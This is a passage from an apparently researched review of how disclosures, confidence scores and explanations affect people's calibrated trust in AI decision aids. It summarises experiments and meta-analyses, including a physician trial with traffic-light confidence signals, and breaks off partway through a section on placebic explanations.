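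Higher ratings can be better calibrated if the system is accurate enough to justify them. Ventura and colleagues measured how far each person's ratings were from several benchmarks, such as the share of correct assessments among the cases that person saw. The distances for the limitation and low-information groups differed significantly in three of six comparisons for case-by-case trust and in four of six for estimated accuracy. The researchers do not say in their main text which group came closer to the benchmarks. The effect of the disclosure therefore depends on the measure, and it isn't clear that the disclosure improved calibration.

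The cases participants saw seemed to matter far more than the introduction. The researchers had prepared five sets of 15 cases, with different mixtures of right and wrong assessments. On average, the set they saw explained 31% of the variation in how far participants' trust ratings were from the benchmarks, and the introduction added 3%. This would agree with earlier work. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) tested stated accuracy, the model's confidence and observed accuracy together, and Ventura's team cites it as evidence that observed accuracy often outweighs the other two.

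Part of this difference is arithmetic, however. Someone who rates every assessment at 70 is 10 points from the benchmark if 80% of her set is correct and 20 points from it if 50% is correct, even though she reacted to nothing she saw. In the trust ratings themselves, the set explained 6.4% of the variation and the introduction explained a further 5.4%. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence for the influence of experience than it appears from the larger figures.

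Calibration also did not improve over the 15 cases. Trust fell slightly as participants went on, but this trend disappeared when the analysis accounted for the introductions. The researchers could not get reliable results from their models of calibration over time. Participants never found out which assessments were correct, so they had little to learn from. A later section covers practice with feedback.

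The study also measured only ratings. Participants didn't have to diagnose a lesion, or accept or reject the advice, so the results can't show whether any introduction would have reduced over-reliance. The three case-by-case ratings were so closely correlated (0.87 or higher) that participants may not have distinguished trust from accuracy.

Even participants who took the warning seriously could do little with it, because it was about how the result changes when the image changes, and they saw only one version of each image. Someone using such a system on a phone could photograph the mark again from a slightly different angle and see whether the score changed sharply. A warning that recommended this would give people a way to find unreliable results themselves.

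### Giving a reason for the errors

Disclosing a weakness also raised trust in a much earlier study than the skin-lesion one. *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet and colleagues, 2003) reports three experiments in which American students looked at slides of terrain and decided, with help from an automated aid, whether a camouflaged soldier was present. At first, the students considered the aid trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the researchers had told them why the aid might err. Students who knew the reason trusted the aid more and relied on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

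Explaining why a good aid makes errors is useful because it keeps people from abandoning the aid after a few visible mistakes. If the aid is poor, however, users may think that they now understand its failures and can therefore ignore them. An organisation that explains its system's errors should expect staff to follow the system more, so it should explain them only if it already knows that the system performs well.

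Explaining why an aid makes errors may do more than excuse them if users learn what to look for. For example, if users knew that a similar aid tends to mistake bushes for people, they could look again whenever it reported a soldier next to a bush. Telling them that "the aid has difficulty with complex scenes" would be much less useful, since they would have to guess which scenes count as complex.

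### Describing the cases that go wrong

The experiment by Cabrera and colleagues comes closest to testing this kind of specific information. It used short "behavior descriptions", which state how a system performs on a particular group of cases. The 225 crowdworkers each classified 30 items in one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. A third of them worked alone, a third saw a simulated AI's answers, and a third saw both the answers and descriptions of the AI's weaknesses. Everyone who saw the AI's answers also read that it was 90% accurate.

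The simulated AI was right 95% of the time on 20 of the items. The other ten belonged to two groups, and it got two out of five right in one group and one out of five in the other. In the bird task, for instance, it confused two species of woodpecker. When an item came from one of these groups, participants in the third condition saw a sentence next to it, such as a warning that the model confuses these two classes 80% of the time.

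People with the AI and the descriptions did significantly better than people working alone in the review and bird tasks, but not in the satellite task, where participants already labelled about 90% of the images correctly without help. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly in any task between people who had the AI with the descriptions and people who had the AI alone, so the results do not show that the descriptions themselves improved it. With about 25 people in each group, however, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

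The clearest evidence for these descriptions comes from the woodpeckers. People who saw only the AI's answer identified these birds less accurately than people working alone. People who also saw the description did better than those who saw only the answer, because the warning stopped them from deferring to the AI on birds they could identify themselves.

In the review task, by contrast, descriptions made no significant difference on the reviews they covered. The AI was wrong in four out of five reviews with more than three exclamation marks. Since a review could only be genuine or fake, participants who reversed its verdict on these would have been right four times out of five. Cabrera's team thinks that participants didn't know whether to override the AI. People who read "The model is 20% accurate for this type of review" have to work out for themselves that they should choose the opposite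 answer. The bird descriptions named the two species that the AI confused, so participants knew which alternative to consider.

Describing an AI's weaknesses might also reassure users about the rest of its output. Cabrera and colleagues believe that people relied more on the AI for the 20 ordinary items when they saw warnings about the others. On average they did, but the difference from people who saw no descriptions was not significant for these items either. The groups' ratings of trust, helpfulness and willingness to use the AI again did not differ significantly, so a trust questionnaire would not have shown the improvement with the woodpeckers.

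The team drew on earlier research to set three requirements for a description. It should suggest whether and how to override the system, be short enough to remember, and cover only failures that are common or serious. How short it can be depends partly on the system. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) points out that people judge a system's accuracy more easily when its errors are consistent and a simple boundary separates them from the cases it gets right. "Wrong on reviews of fewer than 50 words" describes such a boundary. If errors depend on a combination of a dozen features, an accurate description can't be short.

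For a warning to help, users also have to recognise the cases it applies to. Participants in the experiment didn't have to do this themselves because the warning appeared beside each item it concerned. Staff who hear about a weakness in an introductory session must remember it weeks later and recognise the case when it arrives. If software can identify these cases, for example by counting words or checking whether an applicant is self-employed, it should display the warning with them. A confidence score has the same advantage because it also appears with the case.

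Some warning signs are visible only to the user, such as a patient who moved during a scan. The description then has to name something she can see before she knows the right answer. A radiologist can apply the warning "the system is less reliable when the image is blurred" because she can see the blur. "The system sometimes misses early cancers" doesn't help her in the same way, because if she could already tell that there was an early cancer, she would not need the system. An organisation can check a description cheaply before introducing it by giving staff a mix of old cases and seeing whether they pick out the ones it applies to.

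## Showing how sure the system is in each case

A benefits system might recommend rejecting two applications, one with a confidence score of 95% and the other with a score of 60%. Each score is the system's estimate of how likely its recommendation is to be right. The officer can see from the scores that she should spend her time on the second application, even if nobody has worked out in advance which kinds of case the system gets wrong.

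Showing a confidence score helps only if the score is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the system is right. For example, about nine in ten outputs scored 90% should be correct. A system is overconfident if its scores are higher than its accuracy and underconfident if they are lower. Even perfectly calibrated scores don't ensure that users' trust is calibrated, because users may ignore them.

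An organisation can check the scores by collecting past outputs for which it now knows the right answer, grouping them by score, and counting how many in each group were right. It needs many outputs in each group. If 35 out of 50 outputs with a score of about 90% are right, the true rate could plausibly be from the high fifties to the low eighties. If 140 out of 200 are right, the range narrows to between about 63% and 76%.

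Confidence scores must also vary from case to case. A system that is right in 80% of cases and shows 80% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its users learn no more than they would from a single accuracy figure.

### Choosing between one's own judgement and the advice

Suppose a user is right 75% of the time when she works alone, and she defers to the system whenever it shows 90% confidence. If the scores are calibrated, she gets 90 out of 100 such cases right instead of 75. If the system is right in only 70% of those cases, her rule is still sensible, but because the score is too high she gets 70 right, five fewer than she would alone.

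The real loss may be larger, because her 75% is an average over all her cases, and cases with a high score are often easy for people too. If she would have got 85 of these 100 right alone, she loses 15 points by deferring. To use a score well, she therefore needs to estimate her own chances in the case at hand, and that estimate can be as badly calibrated as the system's.

*Are You Really Sure?* (2024) describes an experiment that helped some participants calibrate their confidence in their own answers. When they disagreed with the AI, these participants were more likely than others to choose the answer with the higher confidence, whether it was theirs or the AI's. This improved some measures of appropriate reliance but not others. Calibrating people's self-confidence reduces the errors they make through misplaced confidence in themselves, but it cannot help when the AI gives a wrong answer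 with high confidence.

### Better calibrated trust, but no better decisions

Even good confidence scores may not improve decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked participants to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with advice from a model trained on census data. People and the model performed about equally well alone. Confidence scores helped participants calibrate their trust from case to case. They were more willing to follow the model when its score was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%, but their decisions did not become more accurate.

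The paper suggests that the outcome may depend on whether people have enough knowledge that the AI lacks to make up for its errors. When the confidence score is low, the user is meant to rely on her own judgement, which helps only if her judgement is better than the system's in those cases. If she and the system tend to go wrong on the same cases, her answer will be unreliable too.

An invented example shows how much this matters. A system is right in 75 of 100 yes/no cases, made up of 54 of the 60 where its score is high and 21 of the 40 where its score is low. Two users are each also right in 75 cases when they work alone. Both follow the system when its score is high and decide for themselves when it is low.

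| Correct answers | User who errs on the same cases as the system | User with knowledge the system lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 54 + 21 = 75 | 43 + 32 = 75 |
| High-score cases, following the system | 54 | 54 |
| Low-score cases, deciding alone | 21 | 32 |
| Total with the system | 75 | 86 |

Two users can calibrate their trust in the same way, but only a user who does better than the system on the cases where it is unsure gains from doing so. Before introducing confidence scores, an organisation should therefore find out how well its staff handle those cases without help. If they do no better than the system, it should send those cases to a specialist or collect more information about them.

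### Overconfident and underconfident systems

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when an AI's confidence scores are too high or too low. For each photo of a city, the 126 participants chose one of three possible locations, saw the AI's suggestion with a percentage confidence score, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence score was 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third.

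| | Underconfident (60%) | Calibrated (70%) | Overconfident (80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at which participants adopted the AI's advice | 40% | 57% | 70% |
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 6.5 points | 11.9 points | 7.2 points |
| Participants who noticed that the scores were too low or too high | 29% | – | 26% |

The advice helped all three groups, but miscalibrated scores reduced the benefit by roughly 40%. People adopted more wrong advice from the overconfident system and rejected more correct advice from the underconfident one. The paper gives rates for both kinds of error, but they cannot have the same denominator as the adoption rate, so they are a safer guide to the direction of the effect than to its size. The study also defines calibration loosely, comparing only the average score with overall accuracy. A system could pass that test and still be right in far fewer than 90%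 of the cases it scores at 90%.

Most participants with a miscalibrated system thought its scores were appropriate, and ratings of trust did not differ significantly between the groups.

In a second experiment, Li's team helped another 126 people judge the scores. During a practice phase, they learned whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, were told the right answer after each photo, and saw the AI's overall performance at the end. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated system now recognised the problem. They also trusted the system and its predictions less. The average rating for trust in the predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 with the overconfident AI and from 5.0 to 4.4 with the underconfident one. Participants with the overconfident AI adopted fewer of its errors but rejected more of its right advice, and the extra help did not significantly improve results with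 either system.

The predictions were as accurate as before, so people seem to have treated a fault in the scores as a fault in the advice. Correcting the scores is therefore better than warning users about them. If outputs scored at 80% have been right 70% of the time, the developer can display 70% instead. This correction will hold only while new cases resemble the old ones, so someone has to repeat the check when the caseload changes.

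### A traffic light for doctors

The experiments so far used lay participants and simple classification tasks. In a randomised trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested case-by-case signals on doctors who used a language model (*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint posted in June). The same group had already found that deliberate errors in ChatGPT's suggestions lowered doctors' diagnostic scores, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

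In the new trial, 72 physicians in Pakistan, all with training in the use of language models, worked through six written patient cases. They could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each case. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. Doctors in the control group saw only the recommendations. The others received a "nudge" with two parts:

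- an accuracy anchor, which stated how often ChatGPT reaches the right diagnosis on standard medical test sets
- a confidence signal for the particular case, made up of a percentage and a red, orange or green light

Reviewers marked the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in. According to a copy of the registry entry on Syfrah (2026), doctors earned single points for plausible diagnoses and for findings that supported or opposed them, up to one point for each suggested next step, and 18 points for the most accurate final diagnosis. The final diagnosis therefore counted heavily, but doctors could also earn points for good reasoning that led to a wrong diagnosis.

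The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the control group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). This is encouraging because the participants were trained professionals and the study measured the quality of their diagnoses rather than their reported trust. However, the interval is wide, and the benefit could be very small, as low as 1.4 points.

The headline result also averages all six cases. Doctors could have gained about 15 points from the nudge on the flawed recommendations and nothing on the sound ones, or gained 20 points on the flawed ones and lost about five on the sound ones. These two possibilities would have quite different effects in a clinic, where far fewer than half of the recommendations are likely to contain a serious error. With only two groups, the trial also cannot separate the effect of the anchor from that of the lights. The weak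 results for stated accuracy in other experiments suggest that the lights produced most of the effect, but only a trial that tested each part alone could confirm this.

According to the registry entry, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro Thinking and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the researchers set the lights from these ratings rather than from ChatGPT's estimate of its own accuracy. A red light meant that the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the medical test sets. An orange light meant that it was at or above that level but below 100%, and a green light meant that all three models had given 100%.

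A hospital could produce such signals today. The method needs only three more requests for each recommendation, and it works without knowing the right diagnosis or having access to a model's inner workings. The extra requests would add some cost and delay, and the hospital would need permission to send patient data to each provider. Green signals would probably be rare, since one rating of 99% is enough to turn the signal orange. If nearly every sound recommendation is orange, doctors may soon ignore orange signals.

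It is much less certain that the signals would be as informative in practice. The researchers planted the errors in the trial, and a model may find a planted mistake more easily than one it would have made itself. Qazi and colleagues averaged three models to reduce the influence of each model's miscalibration. Averaging works when the models err on different cases, but if all three share a misconception, the wrong recommendation may get a high rating. One of the three was GPT-5.1, which also produced the advice. Before relying on these signals, a hospital could run the panel on old cases in which ChatGPT made mistakes of its own and count how many of those recommendations get a red signal.

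### Uncertainty in a chatbot's words

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes three main ways developers can obtain a confidence score from a language model. They can use the probabilities the model assigns to words as it generates them, ask the model to state its confidence, or put the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree. None of these directly measures whether an answer is true; a model can, for example, repeat the same false answer ten times.

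Most chatbots don't display a confidence level, so users have to judge an answer by its prose. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's internal confidence, using multiple-choice and short-answer questions. People overestimated how accurate the answers were, especially when the explanations were longer. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than they could have been using the model's internal confidence, which its usual wording did not convey.

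When Steyvers and colleagues changed the explanations so that their wording matched the model's internal confidence, both gaps narrowed. This remedy is promising because it needs no extra display, but it depends on the developer making the chatbot sound unsure when its internal confidence is low. If the internal confidence is too high, the wording will also sound too sure.

Kim and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Villavicencio's team, found that people relied less on a model's wrong answers when it began with a first-person phrase such as "I'm not sure, but...". An impersonal phrase, such as "there is uncertainty, but...", reduced this reliance less. A developer who wants users to notice a doubtful answer therefore has reason to use the first person, although this may also encourage people to think of the chatbot as a person.

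An expression of doubt is a reason for users to check an answer, not to discard it. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right, and expresses doubt in 12 of the 20 wrong answers and 16 of the 80 right ones. The doubt is informative, because it appears in 60% of the wrong answers and only 20% of the right ones. But a user who discarded all 28 doubtful answers would throw away 16 right answers and 12 wrong ones.

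### One score or many

A chatbot's answer often makes several claims, some much more reliable than others. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it helps to show users which parts are doubtful. Their 192 participants were graduates in the United States who did not work in medicine. Each answered eight difficult medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. Half of these answers were wrong. Participants could follow links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

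One group saw no information about uncertainty. Another saw a bar with a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own score. The last group saw the answer with doubtful words shaded in red.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Correct final answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
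| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points | 65.7% |
| Score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points | 61.7% |
| Scores for each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points | 64.6% |
| Shading of individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points | 64.8% |

No display significantly improved accuracy or changed the gap between how often participants accepted right and wrong answers. The paper also reports a second set of acceptance rates that differ by a few points, so small differences in the table mean little. The shaded words significantly increased agreement with the model, by about six points for both right and wrong answers. Perhaps participants took the unshaded words as confirmed, but the experiment did not test this.

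The argument diagram also led people to check less. Participants who saw it clicked on links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues think the diagram may have allowed people to judge the answer's reliability without looking elsewhere. But the scores came from the same model as the answer, so people were replacing an independent check with one that could contain the same mistakes. Accuracy did not fall significantly in this experiment. Although they checked less, participants who saw the diagram were also less confident in their final answers than those without scores.

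Detailed scores could still help, despite these results. Each display used a different method of estimating uncertainty and a different visual design, so the level of detail may not explain why their results differed. The researchers also deliberately did not select for good scores, and they note that current methods are often still overconfident when the answer is wrong, so better scores might have led to better decisions.

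Shading low-probability words can mislead users, because a word's probability partly reflects the choice of wording. A model may divide the probability between "doctor" and "physician" when the fact is not in doubt, and give a false dose a probability close to 100%. A user who checks only the shaded words would then look up the harmless synonym and miss the false dose.

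## Explaining individual outputs: the main types and their average effect

A benefits officer can learn from a low confidence score that a recommendation may be wrong, but not what to look for when she checks it. Developers try to provide that information with explanations. The table gives an example of each common type, mostly from a lender's system that estimates how likely an applicant is to default on a loan.

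| Type | Question it answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Factor weights | Which facts pushed the result up or down? | "Missed payments raised the estimated risk by 25 points." |
| Highlighted image regions | Which part of the picture mattered? | A chest scan with a coloured patch over one area of the lung |
| Similar past cases | Which earlier cases resemble this one? | Three applicants with similar records, all of whom defaulted |
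| Counterfactual | What would have changed the result? | "With no missed payments, the system would have recommended approval." |
| Written rationale | What is the argument for this result? | "The applicant has a steady job, but several recent missed payments suggest financial strain." |

### How software produces explanations

Suppose the lender's system puts an applicant's risk of default at 37%. The explanation starts from a baseline of 20%, the average estimate for all applicants. Missed payments add 25 points and long employment takes off 8:

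20 + 25 − 8 = 37.

This explanation accounts for the output but doesn't show whether 37% is right. The figures would add up even if the missed payments belonged to someone else with the same name, or if the model gave missed payments far too much weight. A loan officer could discover the mix-up by checking the credit file, but she would need data on many borrowers to know that 25 points is too many.

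People can also easily misread the weights as predictions of what would happen if the facts changed. The officer might think the estimate would be 37 − 25 = 12% if the applicant had never missed a payment. It would probably be lower, because the baseline describes an average applicant, who may have missed a few payments.

In a simple model that adds up points, the weights show the actual calculation. In more complex models, factors can have a joint effect, and the explanation software needs a rule for dividing it between them. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) lists SHAP among the most frequently cited methods. SHAP averages what each factor adds over the possible orders in which the factors could enter the calculation. Suppose that missed payments alone would add 15 points for another applicant and a short time in the job alone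 would add 5, but the two together add 30. Missed payments add 15 points if they come first and 25 if they come second, so they get a weight of 20. The short time in the job adds 5 or 15, so it gets 10. The weights add up to 30, but each is 5 points more than the factor would add alone.

Software can find which regions of an image mattered to a model's answer by covering each part in turn. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used software that blacked out a square 20 pixels wide, measured how much the model's score for its chosen answer changed, then moved the square 10 pixels and repeated the test across the whole picture. The regions that changed the score most when covered appeared brightest on a heatmap. This method recorded the size of each change but not its direction, so a bright region may have counted against the answer.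 It also rescaled every heatmap to the same range, so some region looks important even if none mattered much.

The software finds similar past cases by searching its records for the closest matches, which depend on the features it compares. It produces a counterfactual by looking for a small change to the input that would reverse the result. Several changes may work, such as a smaller loan or a longer repayment period, and the developer decides which to show.

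A written rationale usually comes from a language model. Cohen's team gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a puzzle and asked it to choose an answer and explain the logic in three or four lines. The model wrote this explanation as it would any other text, and nobody checked whether it matched the process that produced the answer.

### The argument for explanations

The main argument for explanations is that users who see bad reasons will reject bad advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, mention a medical model whose explanation helped experts in this way. The experts saw that the model treated a history of asthma as lowering a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia, and suspected that it had learned a spurious pattern. Their task was easier than that of a doctor judging one recommendation on her screen, however, because the explanation described the whole model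 and they were examining it at leisure.

The argument assumes that the explanation is faithful, i.e. that it reflects what determined the output. If it doesn't, a system can reach a bad conclusion for one reason and display a better reason. The weights in a simple points model are faithful by construction, but those for a complex model are usually approximations. Written rationales offer the least assurance of faithfulness. *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) cites a 2023 study by Turpin, which found that the step-by-step reasoning language models write before an answer may misrepresent the reasons for it.

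The user must also know enough to judge the reasons. A radiologist can tell whether a heatmap highlights a lesion or a label in the corner of the scan, but a patient may not be able to. Even an expert can't spot wrong advice from reasons that look as sensible as those given for correct advice.

Finally, the user has to look at the explanation and use it to check the AI. Bansal's team analysed a sample of participants' descriptions of how they had used an AI's advice. Of the roughly 330 people in the sample who had seen explanations, 138 mentioned using them, but only 17 said they had used them to check the AI's reasoning. Another 29 had used the highlighted words to read faster. More people may have checked without saying so, since the question was open-ended, but most evidently did not think of explanations as a way to check the AI.

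### More agreement with right and wrong advice

In a 2021 paper, Bansal and colleagues described an experiment designed to correct a weakness in earlier research. Several studies had found that explanations improved people's decisions, but in tasks where the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people scored 51% alone and 75% with the AI's help, while the AI scored 87% by itself. In such a task, people can raise their accuracy simply by following the AI more often.

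The new experiment therefore used tasks in which people and the AI were about equally good. The 1,626 crowdworkers either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from the American law school admission test (LSAT). The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Some participants worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and the rest also saw an explanation. The explanations for the reviews were highlighted words or phrases. Those for the LSAT questions were short arguments that the researchers had adapted from a preparation book or written themselves, so they could not show how the model had reached its answers.

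Participants judged 82% of the beer reviews correctly on their own and 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, compared with 84% for the AI alone. Those who also saw highlighted words supporting the AI's answer scored 88%. None of the explanations significantly improved accuracy over showing just the answer and confidence in any of the three tasks.

These averages combine two opposite effects. On the LSAT questions that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, and on the beer reviews, explanations of the AI's answer led people to accept more of its advice whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. The researchers suggest that most people could see the AI's mistakes on these reviews for themselves and learned to rely on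 it less. Participants found out after each question whether they had been right, which few workplaces can offer.

Bansal's team also tried highlighting the evidence for both possible answers when the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, as the researchers had hoped, but their overall accuracy did not significantly improve.

When a researcher picked the highlighted phrases in the beer reviews, 53% of participants found the explanations useful, compared with 38% when software picked them, but their decisions were not significantly better. The comparison with a confidence score was demanding, and explanations might add more to advice that comes without a score.

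### The average effect across studies

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, show whether Bansal's finding is typical. Most meta-analyses of explanations report a standardised mean difference, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely individuals' scores vary. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 10 percentage points, a standardised difference of 0.5 is five points and 0.09 is just under one point.

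*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) was the first meta-analysis to address the question directly. Felix Haag pooled a larger set of studies in a 2024 workshop paper, *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance*, and a still larger set in his 2026 article. All three analyses cover tasks in which people choose between fixed options. The ranges in the table are 95% confidence intervals.

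| Meta-analysis | Articles | Explained advice compared with no advice | Explained advice compared with unexplained advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues, 2022 | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Haag, 2024 | 14 | 0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | 0.09 (−0.01 to 0.18) |
| Haag, 2026 | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

Most of the benefit in the third column comes from the advice itself, although a vendor could truthfully cite that column as evidence that people decide better with explained advice. Only the last column isolates what the explanation adds. In Haag's 2026 article, 4,589 participants contributed to the comparison with no advice and 7,706 to the comparison with unexplained advice. The estimate of the explanation's effect has hardly changed since 2022. Additional studies have mainly narrowed the interval, which now just excludes zero. The three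 analyses are not independent confirmation of one another because they share many studies.

Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, looking for problems such as unclear random assignment or the removal of participants after the experiment began. Explanations improved performance by 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the average fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so the evidence no longer rules out an average effect of zero.

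The data don't show which type of explanation works best. In the 2026 article, the gain was 0.11 for factor weights (a category that includes heatmaps), 0.07 for similar cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but the differences between types were not significant. The 2024 paper, which covered fewer studies, found almost the reverse order, with 0.18 for similar cases, 0.17 for counterfactuals and 0.06 for factor weights. Neither ranking is a good basis for an organisation's choice of type. Haag did not compare written rationales, so we can infer little from these figures about the explanations that chatbots now give.

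Explanations can also have large effects in particular settings even when the average is small. Schemmer's team estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie between −0.59 and 0.74. That range may be too wide, because they had few studies and counted confidence scores as explanations. Haag found less variation. After he removed five unusual results, the rest varied little more than they would by chance, and the average was 0.10. Explanations seem to have made little difference in most of the experiments, though they had substantial benefits or harms in a few.

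These meta-analyses also pool overall accuracy, not the separate rates at which people accept right and wrong advice. If the AI in many of the experiments was more accurate than the participants, as Bansal's team found in earlier research, the small gain could come entirely from people accepting more of the AI's advice, whether right or wrong.

### People with AI compared with the better of the two

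In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (95% CI 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Neither an explanation from the AI nor a confidence score made a significant difference to either result.

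The benefit of combining people with AI depended heavily on which was better at the task. When people were better, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The researchers think that people who are better at a task may also be better at deciding when to trust the AI. On this evidence, a manager can learn more by comparing her staff's accuracy with the system's than by checking whether the system explains itself.

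Most of those experiments used older AI systems. For generative AI, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers and found a similar pattern. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few papers tested the AI alone.

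This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone (p = 0.002). That is the most favourable pooled result for explanations so far, but it is weak evidence that they caused the gains, because the analysis compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better models or easier tasks. The researchers call the analysis exploratory and did not correct for the number of factors they tested. AI agents selected the papers and extracted the data, and people checked only small samples of that work.

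### Trust compared with performance

Atf and Lewis pooled 90 studies to test whether people trust AI systems more when the systems are more explainable. The correlation was 0.196 (95% confidence interval 0.174 to 0.218). This is weak on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, although the paper's abstract calls it moderate. Explainability accounts for about 4% of the variation in trust (the square of the correlation).

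Even so, the link with trust looks stronger than the effect on performance. If the correlation came from comparing two equal-sized groups, one with explanations and one without, it would correspond to a standardised difference of about 0.4, compared with Haag's estimate of 0.09 for performance. If both figures are roughly right, explanations increase trust several times as much as they improve decisions.

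The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different studies and a correlation doesn't show causation. People who already trust a system may find it easier to understand. The correlation also doesn't distinguish systems that deserved more trust from those that didn't. The paper describes its evidence inconsistently, too. It excludes studies without statistical measures but reports that 30 of the 90 measured trust through methods such as interviews and observation. Individual experiments don't always find the effect. In a hotel-review experiment on appropriate reliance, published by Schemmer and others in 2023, average trust was almost the same with and without explanations.

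### Accuracy and confidence, one stage at a time

Cohen and colleagues separated the effect of an AI's answer from that of its explanation. In their experiment, 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel in a pattern. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and then an explanation, which was a written rationale in one half of the experiment and a heatmap in the other. At each stage they could change their answer, and they rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5.

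| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

The AI's answer made students more accurate, but only the explanation made them significantly more confident (p = 0.010). Confidence in their own answers is not the same as trust in the AI, but here too an explanation changed how people felt without improving their accuracy.

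The explanations did not help students catch the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, their accuracy was 33.7% both before and after the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, a difference of about three answers. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction. It also had no group that looked at the puzzle again without an explanation, so some of the extra confidence may have come from having more time to think.

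In a follow-up, Cohen's team gave similar puzzles to 100 other students, each of whom worked either alone or with one kind of AI support. Those working alone got 24.6% right, and the groups with AI advice got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Students who also saw a rationale, a heatmap or the AI's probabilities for each option did not do significantly better than those who saw only its answer.

One experiment in the same paper was an exception. Eighty students answered LSAT questions with advice from ChatGPT-5, which was right on six out of ten. Those who saw only its answer scored 48.5%, while those who also saw its written rationale scored 72.5%, which was better than the model itself. With the rationale, students agreed with 89.2% of the model's right answers, compared with 62.5% without it, and corrected 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 27.5%. Students shown arguments written by experts,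 taken from Bansal's experiment, scored only 55.5%.

The students became better at both accepting right answers and correcting wrong ones, which is what supporters of explanations hope for. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written argument may suit a verbal problem better than a visual one, but they could not identify the cause because the model and the quality of its rationales also differed between the tasks. Each group had only 20 students, and the evidence on catching errors comes from just four questions. Much of the improvement could be due to the rationale happening to expose the mistake in one or two of them.

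## When explanations make people accept wrong advice

An explanation can give users a reason to accept wrong advice, even though it is meant to help them reject it. It can make the system look competent, leave out a fact that users would object to, distract them from something odd about the case, or persuade them by being well written. Researchers have designed experiments that separate these causes, although several may act at once in practice.

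### Explanations that contain no information

If users take the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence, an empty explanation should raise their trust about as much as a real one. Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tested this idea in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, drawing on an experiment by Langer and colleagues at a library photocopier. When a researcher asked to go first to copy five pages, 60% of people let her if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she said only that she had to make copies, which explained nothing.

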